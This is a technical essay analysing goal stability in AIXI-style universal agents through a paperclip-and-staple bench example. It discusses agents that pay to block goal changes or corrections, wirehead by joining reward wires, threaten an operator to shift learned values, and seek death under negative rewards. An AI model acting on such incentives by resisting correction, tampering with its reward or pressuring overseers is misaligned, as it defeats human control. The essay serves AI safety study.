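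If AIXI knows the reward rule, it builds the machine, because giving up a reward of 5 later gains it 20 and raises its total from 200 to 215. An agent that counts only paperclips, and knows that a timer will make it count staples from cycle 101, doesn't build the machine. In cycle 90 it gives staples no value, so building the machine would lose it five paperclips and gain it nothing, even though the machine would be useful to it from cycle 101.

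This agent has a much stronger incentive to remove the timer. It will make 100 paperclips in its lifetime if it leaves the timer alone, and it can make 200 if it removes the timer at the start. It would therefore give up as many as 99 paperclips to remove the timer, since spending 99 cycles on removing it would still leave the agent with 101. A similar agent that doesn't know about the timer neither builds the machine nor touches the timer.

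| Agent | Builds the staple machine? | Pays to prevent the switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward and knows the rule | Yes | No |
| Has a utility function with the date in it | Yes | No |
| Counts only paperclips and foresees the timer | No | Yes, up to 99 paperclips |
| Counts only paperclips and doesn't foresee the timer | No | No |

For AIXI, preventing the switch would mean stopping the operator from changing the reward rule. It has no reason to do that here because making staples will earn as much reward as making paperclips did. If the staple press jammed half the time, the new rule would lower AIXI's expected reward by 50, and AIXI would give up almost that much reward to keep the old rule. So an agent that resists a switch doesn't necessarily value paperclips for their own sake. The test works only if the agent could earn as much reward after the switch as before it.

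An agent with the date in its utility function might also turn the machine down. A commenter in *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* points out that an agent with one consistent preference for cups before New Year and paperclips after it could work out how many cups are worth one paperclip. The agent at the bench values a staple as much as a paperclip. If it valued a staple at a fifth of a paperclip, the machine's 20 staples would be worth only four paperclips, and it wouldn't give up five paperclips for them. But it would accept a machine that produced 30 staples. An agent that counts only paperclips would refuse the machine no matter how many staples it produced.

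AIXI and the agent with the date both build the machine, so this test doesn't distinguish a goal of reward from a time-indexed goal. The two agents act differently if the operator cancels the switch by convincingly announcing in cycle 90 that only paperclips will ever be rewarded. AIXI then doesn't build the machine, but the agent with the date still does.

The question of what the cup-making agent would do is hard only because it doesn't specify which goal the agent uses now to judge what happens after its goal changes. A participant in the cups discussion instead thinks that the question has no straightforward answer, and that this proves a conflict between intelligence and final goals, which the orthogonality thesis should rule out.

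### Heinisch's agents

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch sets out three ways to fill this gap. She starts with an agent that plans like AIXI but maximises a utility function instead of a reward. On a physical computer, the memory that holds this function could change by accident, programmers could change it to correct a mistake, or the agent could tamper with it. She imagines a screen that shows the agent its current utility function, which may differ from one cycle to the next.

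Let $u_t$ be the function on the screen in cycle $t$, let $h_{1:t}$ be the history up to that cycle, and let $m$ be the last cycle the agent considers. In cycle $k$, the agents maximise the expected values of these sums:

$$\text{Agent 1: } \sum_{t=k}^{m} u_k(h_{1:t}) \qquad \text{Agent 2: } \sum_{t=k}^{m} u_t(h_{1:t}) \qquad \text{Agent 3: } \sum_{t=k}^{m} u_m(h_{1:t})$$

Agent 1 judges the whole future by the utility function it has now, and acts as if it will keep that function. Agent 2 judges each cycle by the function it will have in that cycle. Agent 3 judges everything by the function it will have at the end.

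With the timer at the bench, Agent 1 makes paperclips and ignores the staple machine. Agent 2 builds the machine and behaves just like the agent with the date in its utility function. Agent 3 makes staples from cycle 1, because it will count staples in the end.

A commenter on Heinisch's post proposed a fourth agent. Like Agent 1, it judges the future by its current utility function, but it correctly predicts that it will use a different one to choose its later actions. At the bench, this agent would give up 99 paperclips to remove the timer. Heinisch first thought it was the same as Agent 2. After the commenter explained the difference, Heinisch wrote that the agent was "not really AIXI anymore" but that she liked it.

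The commenter compares Agent 4 to a set of agents, one for each utility function, that play a game against each other. Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent with changing discount weights in much the same way.

### A game in two steps

A small game in another exchange under the post distinguishes Agent 4 from Agent 1. The agent sends A or B, then sends A or B again. Between the two steps, a program predictably changes the payoffs stored in the agent's memory.

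| Letters sent | Original payoff | Payoff after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 plans to send A twice for a payoff of 10, so it sends the first A. The payoffs then change, making a second A worth −1 and a B worth 10, so it sends B. A followed by B is the worst possible result under the original payoffs, which the agent was trying to maximise when it sent the A.

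Agent 4 works backwards from the second step. Whatever it sends first, it will then prefer B, because 10 is more than −1 and 1 is more than 0. That leaves a choice between AB and BB, worth −1 and 1 under the original payoffs, so it sends B first and settles for 1.

If the whole payoff counts in the second step, Agents 2 and 3 send A and then B on purpose and collect the new payoff of 10. An observer who saw only the letters couldn't distinguish them from Agent 1, which sent the same letters by mistake. Offering to block the program would help the observer a little. Agent 4 would give up as much as 9 to block it, since without the change it could send A twice and get 10 instead of 1. Agents 1 and 2 would give up nothing because both expect 10 with or without the change, but only Agent 2 is right.

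The person who proposed the game asked whether Agent 1, built on AIXI, would be clever enough to send B first. Heinisch assumed that it would not, because AIXI doesn't model itself as part of its environment. She tentatively suggested one way around this. If a scaled-down model of AIXI predicted the agent's actions well, then after many observations an environment containing such a model might become one of the simplest hypotheses that fit them.

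### The Simpleton Gambit

In the cases above, the utility function changes whatever the agent does, except when the agent is offered a way to prevent it. Heinisch also considers an agent that can choose its next utility function. She borrows Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, a bargain in which the agent receives maximal utility for ever if it agrees to become a Simpleton, an agent that takes the same default action in every later cycle. In Heinisch's version, the Simpleton's utility function gives every possible future the same maximal score.

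Suppose that the most an agent can score in a cycle is 1, and that it currently scores 0.9 on average because the paperclip press sometimes jams. Suppose also that accepting the bargain takes up the present cycle, so the agent scores nothing in it. With $n$ cycles left after this one, Agent 2 compares

$$\text{accept: } n \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 0.9 + 0.9\,n.$$

The agent accepts the bargain if $n$ is greater than 9. With 100 cycles left, the bargain is worth 100 and honest work is worth 90.9, so it accepts. It refuses with five cycles left, because the bargain is then worth 5 and honest work 5.4.

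Agent 3 always accepts the rewrite, because it judges every cycle by the function it ends up with. Agent 4 refuses if the default action produces no paperclips, because it judges the Simpleton's future by its own present function. Agent 1 expects to go on as before either way. Heinisch says Agent 1's choice depends on whether its current utility function refers to the memory location where the function is stored.

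Heinisch rejected Agent 1 as inconsistent because it plans for opportunities that it predictably won't take, and Agent 3 because it would tamper with its own goal whenever it could. She then invited readers to find flaws in the remaining option, Agent 2. A commenter soon replied that Agent 2 would try to acquire utility functions that were easy to satisfy, and she agreed that it probably would if enough cycles remained. She had already compared its behavior to that of people who choose bliss over the power to achieve things later, and to the advice in self-help books to choose goals for the happiness of achieving them.

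Agent 2's weakness shows that a fixed goal is not necessarily a safe one. The screen is part of what the agent observes, so a complete history includes which function was on the screen in each cycle. Agent 2 can therefore score every complete history in advance, and if its lifetime is fixed, it ranks them the same way in every cycle. Its goal of doing well by whatever function it has at the time stays the same even when it turns itself into a Simpleton. AIXI's goal is constant in the same way, with the operator's reward rule in place of the screen. By contrast, Agent 4's ranking would change if someone rewrote its function, which is why it tries to prevent the rewrite.

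### Three value functions

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents a set of theorems meant to make precise a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it.

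In this model, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the utility function that the agent will use in the next cycle. An agent that selects its current function leaves itself unchanged. In a second version of the model, the agent selects its next policy directly. The agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overestimates what a real machine could do. If an agent with this much freedom keeps its goal, a less capable one should too.

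Learning doesn't count as self-modification here. An agent that behaves differently after seeing new data may still be following the same policy. AIXI keeps the same policy when it switches from paperclips to staples, because its equation already determined what it would do if paperclips stopped producing reward.

The three agents differ in which utility function they use to judge the future and in how they predict their own later actions. All three discount geometrically, by a factor of $\gamma$ per cycle.

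| Agent | Maximises the expected value, from cycle $t$, of | Assumes that its later actions will come from |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})$ | Its present policy |
| Ignorant | $\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_{1:k})$ | Its present policy |
| Realistic | $\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_{1:k})$ | Whatever policy it will have by then |

Apart from the discounting, the ignorant agent is close to Heinisch's Agent 1, the hedonistic agent to her Agent 2, and the realistic agent to Agent 4. Everitt and colleagues use the original utility function $u_1$ to measure how well each of their agents performs, assuming that $u_1$ captures what the designer wanted.

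The hedonistic agent does best, by its own standard, if it immediately adopts a function that gives every history a score of 1. Scores can't exceed 1, so the total

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

is the highest that any policy could reach. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, this is 10, while an agent that kept its old function and averaged 0.5 per cycle would get 5. The bargain is even better than the one Heinisch's Agent 2 considers, because the subscript $k+1$ means that the new function already applies in the cycle when the agent adopts it. The result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later actions.

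Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The designers want it to find good moves, but a bug also lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. A hedonistic agent types the command, and from then on it has no reason to play well. It may not mind being shut down. Worse, it may care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

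The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. It assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, so it calculates the same value for any two modifications that have the same effect on the world. It might therefore damage itself by accident, as a Mars rover would if it drove into a rock and broke its own computer. Everitt and colleagues say that agents are typically ignorant if their designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself. That assumption is built into AIXI's equation. An AIXI program on a real computer might predict that its actions would stop having any effect after cycle 100, but it cannot represent itself choosing actions by a different equation.

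The realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. Suppose a new policy would choose a worse action than the present one, judged by $u_1$, after some percept the agent might receive next. The agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so adopting that policy would lower the value it expects, and an optimal agent won't do that. Its next policy must therefore be as good as its present one, and the same argument applies in every later cycle. If the chess player is realistic, it sees that a version of itself with a perfect score in every situation would play worse chess, so it doesn't type the command.

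Hibbard had already proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which showed that an agent will not modify its utility function or the way it discounts the future if it modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement. He thought this condition reasonable because there is little point in self-modification that brings no gain. Everitt and colleagues don't need the condition, because their realistic agent never harms itself, however it breaks ties. They note that Hibbard's result would also hold for an ignorant agent, which is safe only as long as it avoids changes that seem to bring no gain.

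On this account, the ability to self-modify is harmless exactly when the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. The designer of such an agent doesn't have to penalize self-modification, which is useful because some changes are good, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster without changing its choices.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how it could learn this. The guarantee holds only in situations that the agent actually reaches, and only for changes that the agent makes to itself, not changes that someone else makes to it. It also doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its percepts. The realistic chess player keeps its utility function but may still alter the chess program so that it rewards it for lost games, much as an agent with a delusion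 box would.

Even when the theorem applies, the designer may not like the result. If $u_1$ contains a mistake, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. If the designer meant $u_1$ to improve as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent may modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. At the bench, it would disable the timer even if the operator had installed it for a good reason.

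### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Omohundro's claim is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. Preserving one's goals is usually counted among these intermediate goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that it shouldn't be.

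One argument starts from a distinction between means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Defenders of the convergence thesis rely only on means-rationality because they want the thesis to hold for agents with any final goal. But means-rationality concerns the goals an agent has. According to the argument, an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because before abandoning the goal it hasn't yet failed at anything, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

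In a simplified version of one of Southan and colleagues' examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. Southan and colleagues would say that she was not irrational at any time. They claim only that means-rationality permits intelligent agents to drop their goals, not that such agents will in fact do so. They don't deny that pressing the button would have made a blue wall more likely.

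The natural reply is that Marian was irrational on the first day, because she wanted a blue wall, knew she wouldn't get one without pressing the button, and still didn't press it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure it will later lack the means to its end. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has that goal when it fails to achieve it.

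The exception is hard to defend. Whether someone is irrational about means depends on what she chooses, not on whether she later fails, because luck can make a careful planner fail or a careless one succeed. If Marian had thrown away her only brush on the first evening, we would have called that irrational without waiting to see what she wanted in the morning.

One could also reply that someone who doesn't mind whether the wall ever gets painted hardly has a goal of painting it. Southan and colleagues can answer that a goal is just an end an agent intends to bring about, and that a machine might pursue one without caring about it as people care about theirs. That is possible, but we would still need to know how such a machine compares a future in which it keeps the goal with one in which it doesn't.

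A designer could build the machine to count a cycle as a failure only if it doesn't produce what it wants at the time. If the presses never jam, the machine at the bench expects no failures whether or not it removes the timer, so it is indifferent, as the argument suggests. But if the paperclip press jams one time in ten, the machine expects 20 failures from 200 cycles of wanting paperclips. It could avoid nearly all of them by adopting a goal at which it can't fail, so it has a reason to abandon its goal, like the hedonistic agent. Southan has said that his argument isn't about agents of this kind, and that abandoning a goal needn't satisfy anything as long as it leaves nothing dissatisfied. Still, it is difficult to write a rule for choosing actions that makes an agent indifferent to losing its goal without also giving it a reason to swap a hard goal for an easy one.

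Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent preserves its goal only if it judges the future by its current utility function. Southan and colleagues in effect deny that means-rationality tells an agent to judge the future that way. Both could be right. Agent 2, for example, would accept the Simpleton Gambit without being confused about means.

A weaker version of the convergence thesis may also survive. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were picked at random. He finds that instrumental rationality biases the agent towards preserving those desires. Such a bias allows exceptions, so it doesn't depend on whether abandoning a goal is ever strictly irrational.

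If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent at the bench that leaves its timer alone may know about the timer, want only paperclips and still be rational, so an observer learns less from a lack of resistance. Building the staple machine is still informative, because an agent that wants only paperclips has that goal in cycle 90, and building the machine would immediately leave it with five fewer paperclips. A rational agent that builds the machine must therefore already value the staples or whatever they will bring.

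## How to specify an objective to a universal agent

An operator who wants an agent like AIXI to make paperclips can specify that goal through the rewards she sends, a utility function over histories or environments, or a rule for learning a utility function from evidence. Each method keeps something in the agent fixed, but not always the thing she cares about.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

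Specifying an objective through reward requires the least from the operator, because she doesn't have to write anything into the agent. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Hutter write that the agent tries to get as much reward as it can, "so in a sense its goal is fixed". They don't think this limits the agent, because they leave open what causes the reward.

But AIXI has to infer the task from its rewards, and any finite record of rewards fits many rules, as the record of the first hundred cycles at the bench did. The operator can correct a wrong guess by waiting for a cycle in which the rules assign different rewards and sending the one that the true rule assigns.

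*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a mistake that she can't correct this way. Suppose she sends a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies her, and leaves the agent to work out what. It may conclude that paperclips in the tray satisfied her. It may also conclude that sending the reward satisfied her, and "no observation can refute that", because the agent learns about her satisfaction only from rewards, and every reward it receives fits the theory that she wanted a reward to arrive.

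For AIXI, these become two hypotheses about when rewards come. Under Tray, a reward comes whenever a new paperclip lands in the tray. Under Signal, it comes whenever current flows in the wire to the agent. As long as a sensor in the tray controls the current, the two hypotheses make the same predictions. AIXI can distinguish them by joining two wires by hand for one cycle.

It often has a good reason to try. With the press that jams one time in ten, honest work earns 0.9 per cycle on average. If Tray is true, joining the wires earns nothing, and AIXI goes back to work in the next cycle. If Signal is true, it earns 1 in this cycle and in each of the $n$ cycles that remain. Let $p$ be the probability of Signal. The test is worthwhile if

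$$p(1+n) + (1-p)\,0.9\,n > 0.9\,(1+n), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{0.9}{1+0.1\,n}.$$

With 100 cycles remaining, AIXI should run the test if it thinks Signal is more than about 8% likely. With 1,000 remaining, less than 1% is enough. If it had to choose permanently between the wires and the press, it would need to be 90% sure of Signal to choose the wires. AIXI's reward does arrive through the wire, so the test succeeds.

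Cohen and colleagues say that their argument depends on a few assumptions. At the bench, it needs at least the following.

| The argument needs | How this could fail | Does it fail for AIXI? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent considers Signal | A simple learner may have no concept of its reward wire | No, because AIXI considers every program |
| The agent isn't nearly certain of Tray at the start | The designer may build in a strong bias | Only if Tray is several bits shorter |
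| The test is cheap | Joining the wires may burn out the processor | It depends on the bench |
| The agent's actions can reach the reward | A program that only outputs chess moves may have no way to touch it | It depends on the bench |
| People can't stop the agent | They may notice in time and disconnect it | It depends on the people |
| The agent chooses actions by predicted reward | A machine trained with rewards may choose some other way | No, by definition |

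The bias doesn't have to be very large. If Tray is four bits shorter than Signal, the odds in its favour are 16 to 1, and Signal's probability of about 6% is too low for a test with 100 cycles remaining. Seven bits would prevent the test with 1,000 remaining. But there is little reason to expect Tray to be shorter, since it has to connect the reward to a paperclip in a tray, while Signal can stop at the wire. (The lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine.)

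Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary of the argument, accepts that an AI with a restricted set of actions is an exception, but adds that internet access could make many complex actions available. It also expects an advanced agent to beat a weaker opponent at any game the agent can win, and compares people's chances against such an agent to their chances against the Go program AlphaGo. That comparison assumes the agent can win, but people design the bench and may be able to design one where no available action reaches the reward.

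Another question is whether advanced RL agents really optimise reward. It appears on the page for Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, but it arises only for trained machines, not for AIXI.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies but have concerns about them. The remedies include imitation learning, where the agent copies people; quantilization, where it picks at random from the better ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one; and myopia, where it counts reward from only the next few cycles. An agent that counts only five cycles, including the present one, has an $n$ of 4 and would need to think Signal 64% likely before it ran the test. But if it found out by accident that holding the wires together produced reward, it would hold them together however short its horizon was.

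### A utility function over histories

The operator could instead replace the reward with a function that scores the agent's history. This includes everything she could do with reward, because one such function adds up the rewards in the history. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch calls finding a suitable function "strictly harder" than specifying rewards, because the designer has to know the function ahead of time.

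An operator with a reward button can look at each product and decide whether she likes it. She may be able to recognise a good paperclip but not define one. To write a utility function instead, she has to decide in advance how many paperclips each possible sequence of camera images shows. Even a camera with 100 black-and-white pixels can produce about $10^{30}$ different images, and the agent may find ways to produce images that she never imagined.

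Heinisch also calls the approach "strictly safer", for the same reasons. Presumably she means that since every reward scheme is also a utility function, the best utility function must be at least as safe as the best reward scheme. That is true, but the operator may not find the best function. If the operator's function counts a photograph as a paperclip, it would have been better to look in the tray and then press a reward button.

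The agent now prefers histories that seem to contain paperclips, and this preference stays fixed even if the operator changes her mind. She can no longer redirect the agent by rewarding staples.

The agent can still fake its inputs, since such a function depends only on what reaches the agent. Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, grants that the function helps a little, because a history includes the agent's actions and the function can penalize any action that looks like tampering with the camera. But the agent would exploit any gap in that penalty, so the penalty would have to be perfect.

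Heinisch and Mennen each replaced the reward in AIXI's equation directly. Wyeth and Hutter find that the agent has a best policy whenever the replacement is a continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if differences late enough in a history can change its value only by a tiny amount. A count of paperclips with geometric discounting is continuous, since everything after cycle 1,000 adds almost nothing. A function that gives 1 for making infinitely many paperclips and 0 otherwise isn't continuous, because no finite part of a history determines its value. Mennen imposes a similar condition on his agent to exclude cases where it would always do slightly better by waiting one more cycle.

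### A utility function over environments

Mennen proposes scoring what happens in the environment instead of what the agent sees. In his model, the program that runs the world and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so the utility function should take the program and the actions as its inputs.

The function can't just replace the sum of rewards in AIXI's equation, because that sum is outside the sum over programs, where there is no particular program to score. Mennen first moves the rewards inside. This changes nothing, since all the programs that produce the same percepts produce the same rewards. He can then replace the rewards with a function $u$ of the program and the actions. If we leave rewards out of the percepts, the agent takes the action

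$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1..o_m} u(q,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

This agent can tell Workshop from Projector, the two programs that show the camera the same paperclips, though only Workshop contains any. Mennen's $u$ would count real paperclips in Workshop and none from the press in Projector. The agent would therefore use the hand tool if Projector were the more likely program, which AIXI would never do. Mennen concludes that there is no danger of this agent faking its inputs.

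That is right if $u$ reads every program correctly, but the programs don't share a list of objects. One might store the line "clips = 41" without simulating any atoms. Another might simulate every atom in a scrambled order, and a third might run two copies of the workshop and show the agent only one. Whoever defines $u$ has to decide whether the line of text counts as 41 paperclips and whether the second copy counts.

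Mistakes in $u$ don't average out, because the agent seeks high-scoring actions. Suppose $u$ is correct for programs with 99% of the weight, but in a program with the other 1% it treats a harmless counter as a tally of paperclips. If one action makes that counter jump by 1,000, the agent values the action at ten paperclips and will choose it over making a real one. Mennen assumes that $u$ is bounded so that the sums converge, and a bound also limits this kind of damage. But even if the agent could score at most 200 paperclips in its lifetime, the same mistake could still be worth two.

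The designer could allow only programs that keep a list of objects in a standard format. Then $u$ would just have to look up "paperclip". But the true laws of the world might not fit the format, and programs could put anything under the label as long as they predicted the right images.

There is also less difference between Mennen's function and a function over histories than there seems to be. For a complete history $h$, let $v(h)$ be the average score of the programs that fit it, weighted by the universal prior:

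$$v(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q,a_1..a_m)}{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}}.$$

An agent that maximises the expected value of $v$ takes the same actions as Mennen's agent. If Workshop has a probability of 8/9, then $v$ gives 8/9 of a point each time the press seems to make a paperclip. So, as far as the agent's choices go, a goal about the world can be expressed as a utility function over histories. With Mennen's method, the designer doesn't have to build this inference into the function by hand. The method also passes the ranking test for a fixed goal, since each complete history's score under $v$ stays the same from cycle to cycle.

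*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the related point that a reward based on the agent's history can capture any task that a reward based on its beliefs can. A belief state summarises the history, so it can't contain information that the history lacks. One kind of reward may still be easier to design or train than the other.

If the history doesn't reveal whether the agent has done the task, neither kind of reward can detect it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests giving reward only when the agent has clearly completed the task, so that the agent has a reason to produce evidence. At the bench, the operator could reward the agent for a paperclip only after it has put the paperclip on a scale and bent it in front of the camera. That would expose Projector, which contains nothing to weigh, but not a delusion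 box that also faked the scale's reading.

Another objection is that none of the agent's programs may model the real world exactly. If the world contains computers as powerful as the agent, every program the agent considers is only an approximation. As evidence accumulates, the agent comes to favor the approximations that best predict the camera images, but these may not count the paperclips correctly. For example, an approximation can leave out a sealed crate that never affects the camera and still predict the images just as well. If the crate holds 10,000 paperclips, the approximation omits most of what the operator cares about.

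A good approximation of the physics would probably include the crate if programs that predict well also describe the world in terms close to ours, but the universal prior doesn't guarantee that they do.

### Learning what to value

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that doesn't need its designer to choose the final utility function. It starts with a pool of candidate functions $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ and a rule that says how probable each one is, given a history. The agent values a complete history at

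$$V(h)=\sum_i P(u_i\mid h)\,u_i(h).$$

The pool and the rule $P$ stay the same, while the candidates' weights change with the evidence. $V$ is therefore a fixed function of complete histories, even though the agent may pursue paperclips today and staples tomorrow.

Suppose that 100 cycles remain and that the operator wants either paperclips or staples, with equal probability. The agent can spend one cycle asking her, and she will answer truthfully. If it doesn't ask, it can make 100 products with an even chance that they are the right kind, for an expected value of 50. The agent therefore asks, because it can then make 99 products that are certainly the right kind, for a value of 99.

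The agent asks because it judges each future by the evidence that future will contain. An agent that in each cycle scored the whole future with its current weights would count every product as half a success, whatever she was going to say. Asking would lower its expected value from 50 to 49.5, so it wouldn't ask. If it overheard the answer anyway, it would change how it ranks futures, as the agent with the timer does.

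For Dewey's agent, most of the difficulty is in the rule $P$. Suppose the rule takes the operator's word as proof, however the agent obtained it. Suppose also that the paperclip press jams half the time and the staple press never jams. If the agent asks honestly, it expects

$$\tfrac12\cdot 99+\tfrac12\cdot 49.5 = 74.25.$$

If the agent spends the cycle threatening her until she says "staples", it gets 99. A better rule would treat an answer given under threat as no evidence. The candidates would then keep their equal weights and the threat would be worth only 49.5, so the agent would ask honestly. But the rule would have to use the agent's history to recognise every form of pressure, including subtle ones.

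The operator may also change her mind. If the pool contains only "paperclips always" and "staples always", the agent has to treat her new request as evidence about what she wanted all along. Suppose the odds in favour of paperclips have reached 1,000 to 1, and her request for staples is ten times as likely if she has always wanted staples. The odds fall to 100 to 1, so the agent keeps making paperclips. It can follow her only if someone has put a suitable candidate into the pool, such as "paperclips until cycle 100, then staples" or one that refers to whatever she wants at the time.

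Cohen and colleagues' argument is about agents that learn their goals, so it applies here too. If the evidence consists of rewards and the pool of possible goals includes "make rewards arrive", the evidence can't rule that goal out. A designer who knows this can leave it out of the pool or give it very little weight. With AIXI she can do neither, because Signal is one of the programs and its weight depends only on its length.

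### Death and the zero point of reward

A designer who uses rewards also has to choose their numerical values. Adding the same amount to every reward matters only if the agent's choices affect how long it lives. Over a fixed lifetime of 200 cycles, it raises every total equally.

Some of the programs that fit AIXI's history produce no next percept, because they compute forever without further output. No general procedure can identify and remove them all. If they have 5% of the remaining weight, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept add up to only 95%.

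Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 5% as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent that maximises value treats death exactly like entering a state it can never leave, where it receives a reward of 0 in every cycle. The 0 arises because there are no more rewards to add up, so nobody has to write it into the agent.

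Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions, which we can picture as two presses. The safe press pays 1. The risky press pays 2, but half the time it destroys the agent before the payment arrives. The agent gives the payments weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. If it always uses the safe press, the value is 1. If it always uses the risky press, its chance of surviving to collect the payment in cycle $t$ is $2^{-t}$, so the value is

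$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23.$$

The agent uses the safe press. If we subtract 3 from both payments, the safe press pays −2 and the risky one pays −1. The safe press is worth −2, but the risky press is worth only −1/3 because an agent using it will probably die before it collects many of the negative payments. The agent therefore uses the risky press.

| Payments (safe, risky) | Reward per cycle after death | Value of safe press | Value of risky press | Choice |
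|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Safe |
| −2, −1 | 0 | −2 | −0.33 | Risky |
| −2, −1 | −3 | −2 | −2.33 | Safe |

In the last row, the designer adds an explicit death state and subtracts 3 from its reward too, which restores the original choice. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change the choice in any row.

Subtracting a constant can make the agent risk its life even while every reward stays positive. If the designer subtracts 0.6, the rewards become 0.4 and 1.4, and the values become 0.40 for the safe press and 0.47 for the risky one. The agent now prefers the risky press because each further cycle of life is worth less compared with the extra reward. Its preference switches when the designer subtracts more than 0.5.

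Martin and colleagues prove two general results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. A designer could cause this by accident, because a reward of -1 for every jam and 0 for each paperclip looks equivalent to a reward of 1 for each paperclip. But if the agent can't avoid jams forever, every long life has a negative total reward, and dying immediately is better because it gives a total of 0.

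AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, and that experience is misleading. Suppose each cycle carries a 10% chance of death, and AIXI also considers an environment that is otherwise the same but never kills it. Each cycle AIXI survives shifts the odds towards the harmless environment, and after 100 cycles they have shifted by a factor of about 38,000. Only death could shift them back, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI goes on living, its estimated chance of death on the path it actually follows falls to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, like jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

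They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. Such an agent would seek its own death, so once it became capable enough it might destroy itself instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that it would be hard to give it a safe way to die. The operator would also have to accept an agent that makes paperclips only until it can destroy itself.

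Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability has to mean death, and say they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. They propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next, and their agent then assumes the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as the death interpretation. But subtracting 3 from every reward makes the lowest one −3, so the agent chooses as in the last row of the table. Under this interpretation, a shift in the rewards never changes the agent's choice. They acknowledge that ignorance by itself doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their utility functions can also score histories that stop early, so a designer who prefers the death interpretation can set the value of death herself instead of accepting the default of 0.

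### Agents inside their environment

Under either interpretation, AIXI cannot represent its death as something that happens to a machine in the world, because its hypotheses describe only its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine a variant they call joint AIXI, which uses the universal prior to predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence.

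Joint AIXI still maximises the sum of its rewards. Including the agent in its own hypotheses changes what it believes about the bench, but doesn't give it a goal about paperclips.

It also changes what counts as evidence, because a hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, even if it doesn't help predict the percepts. If the programs that best predict AIXI joining the wires also imply that the operator has gone home, then joining the wires becomes evidence that she has gone home.

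This can prevent joint AIXI from learning something very simple. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats each action as a percept. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes. But for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match the action. The sequence has to be uncomputable, and the proof treats the actions as if an adversary had picked them. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice.

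The missing probability also affects what joint AIXI learns. If joint AIXI rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

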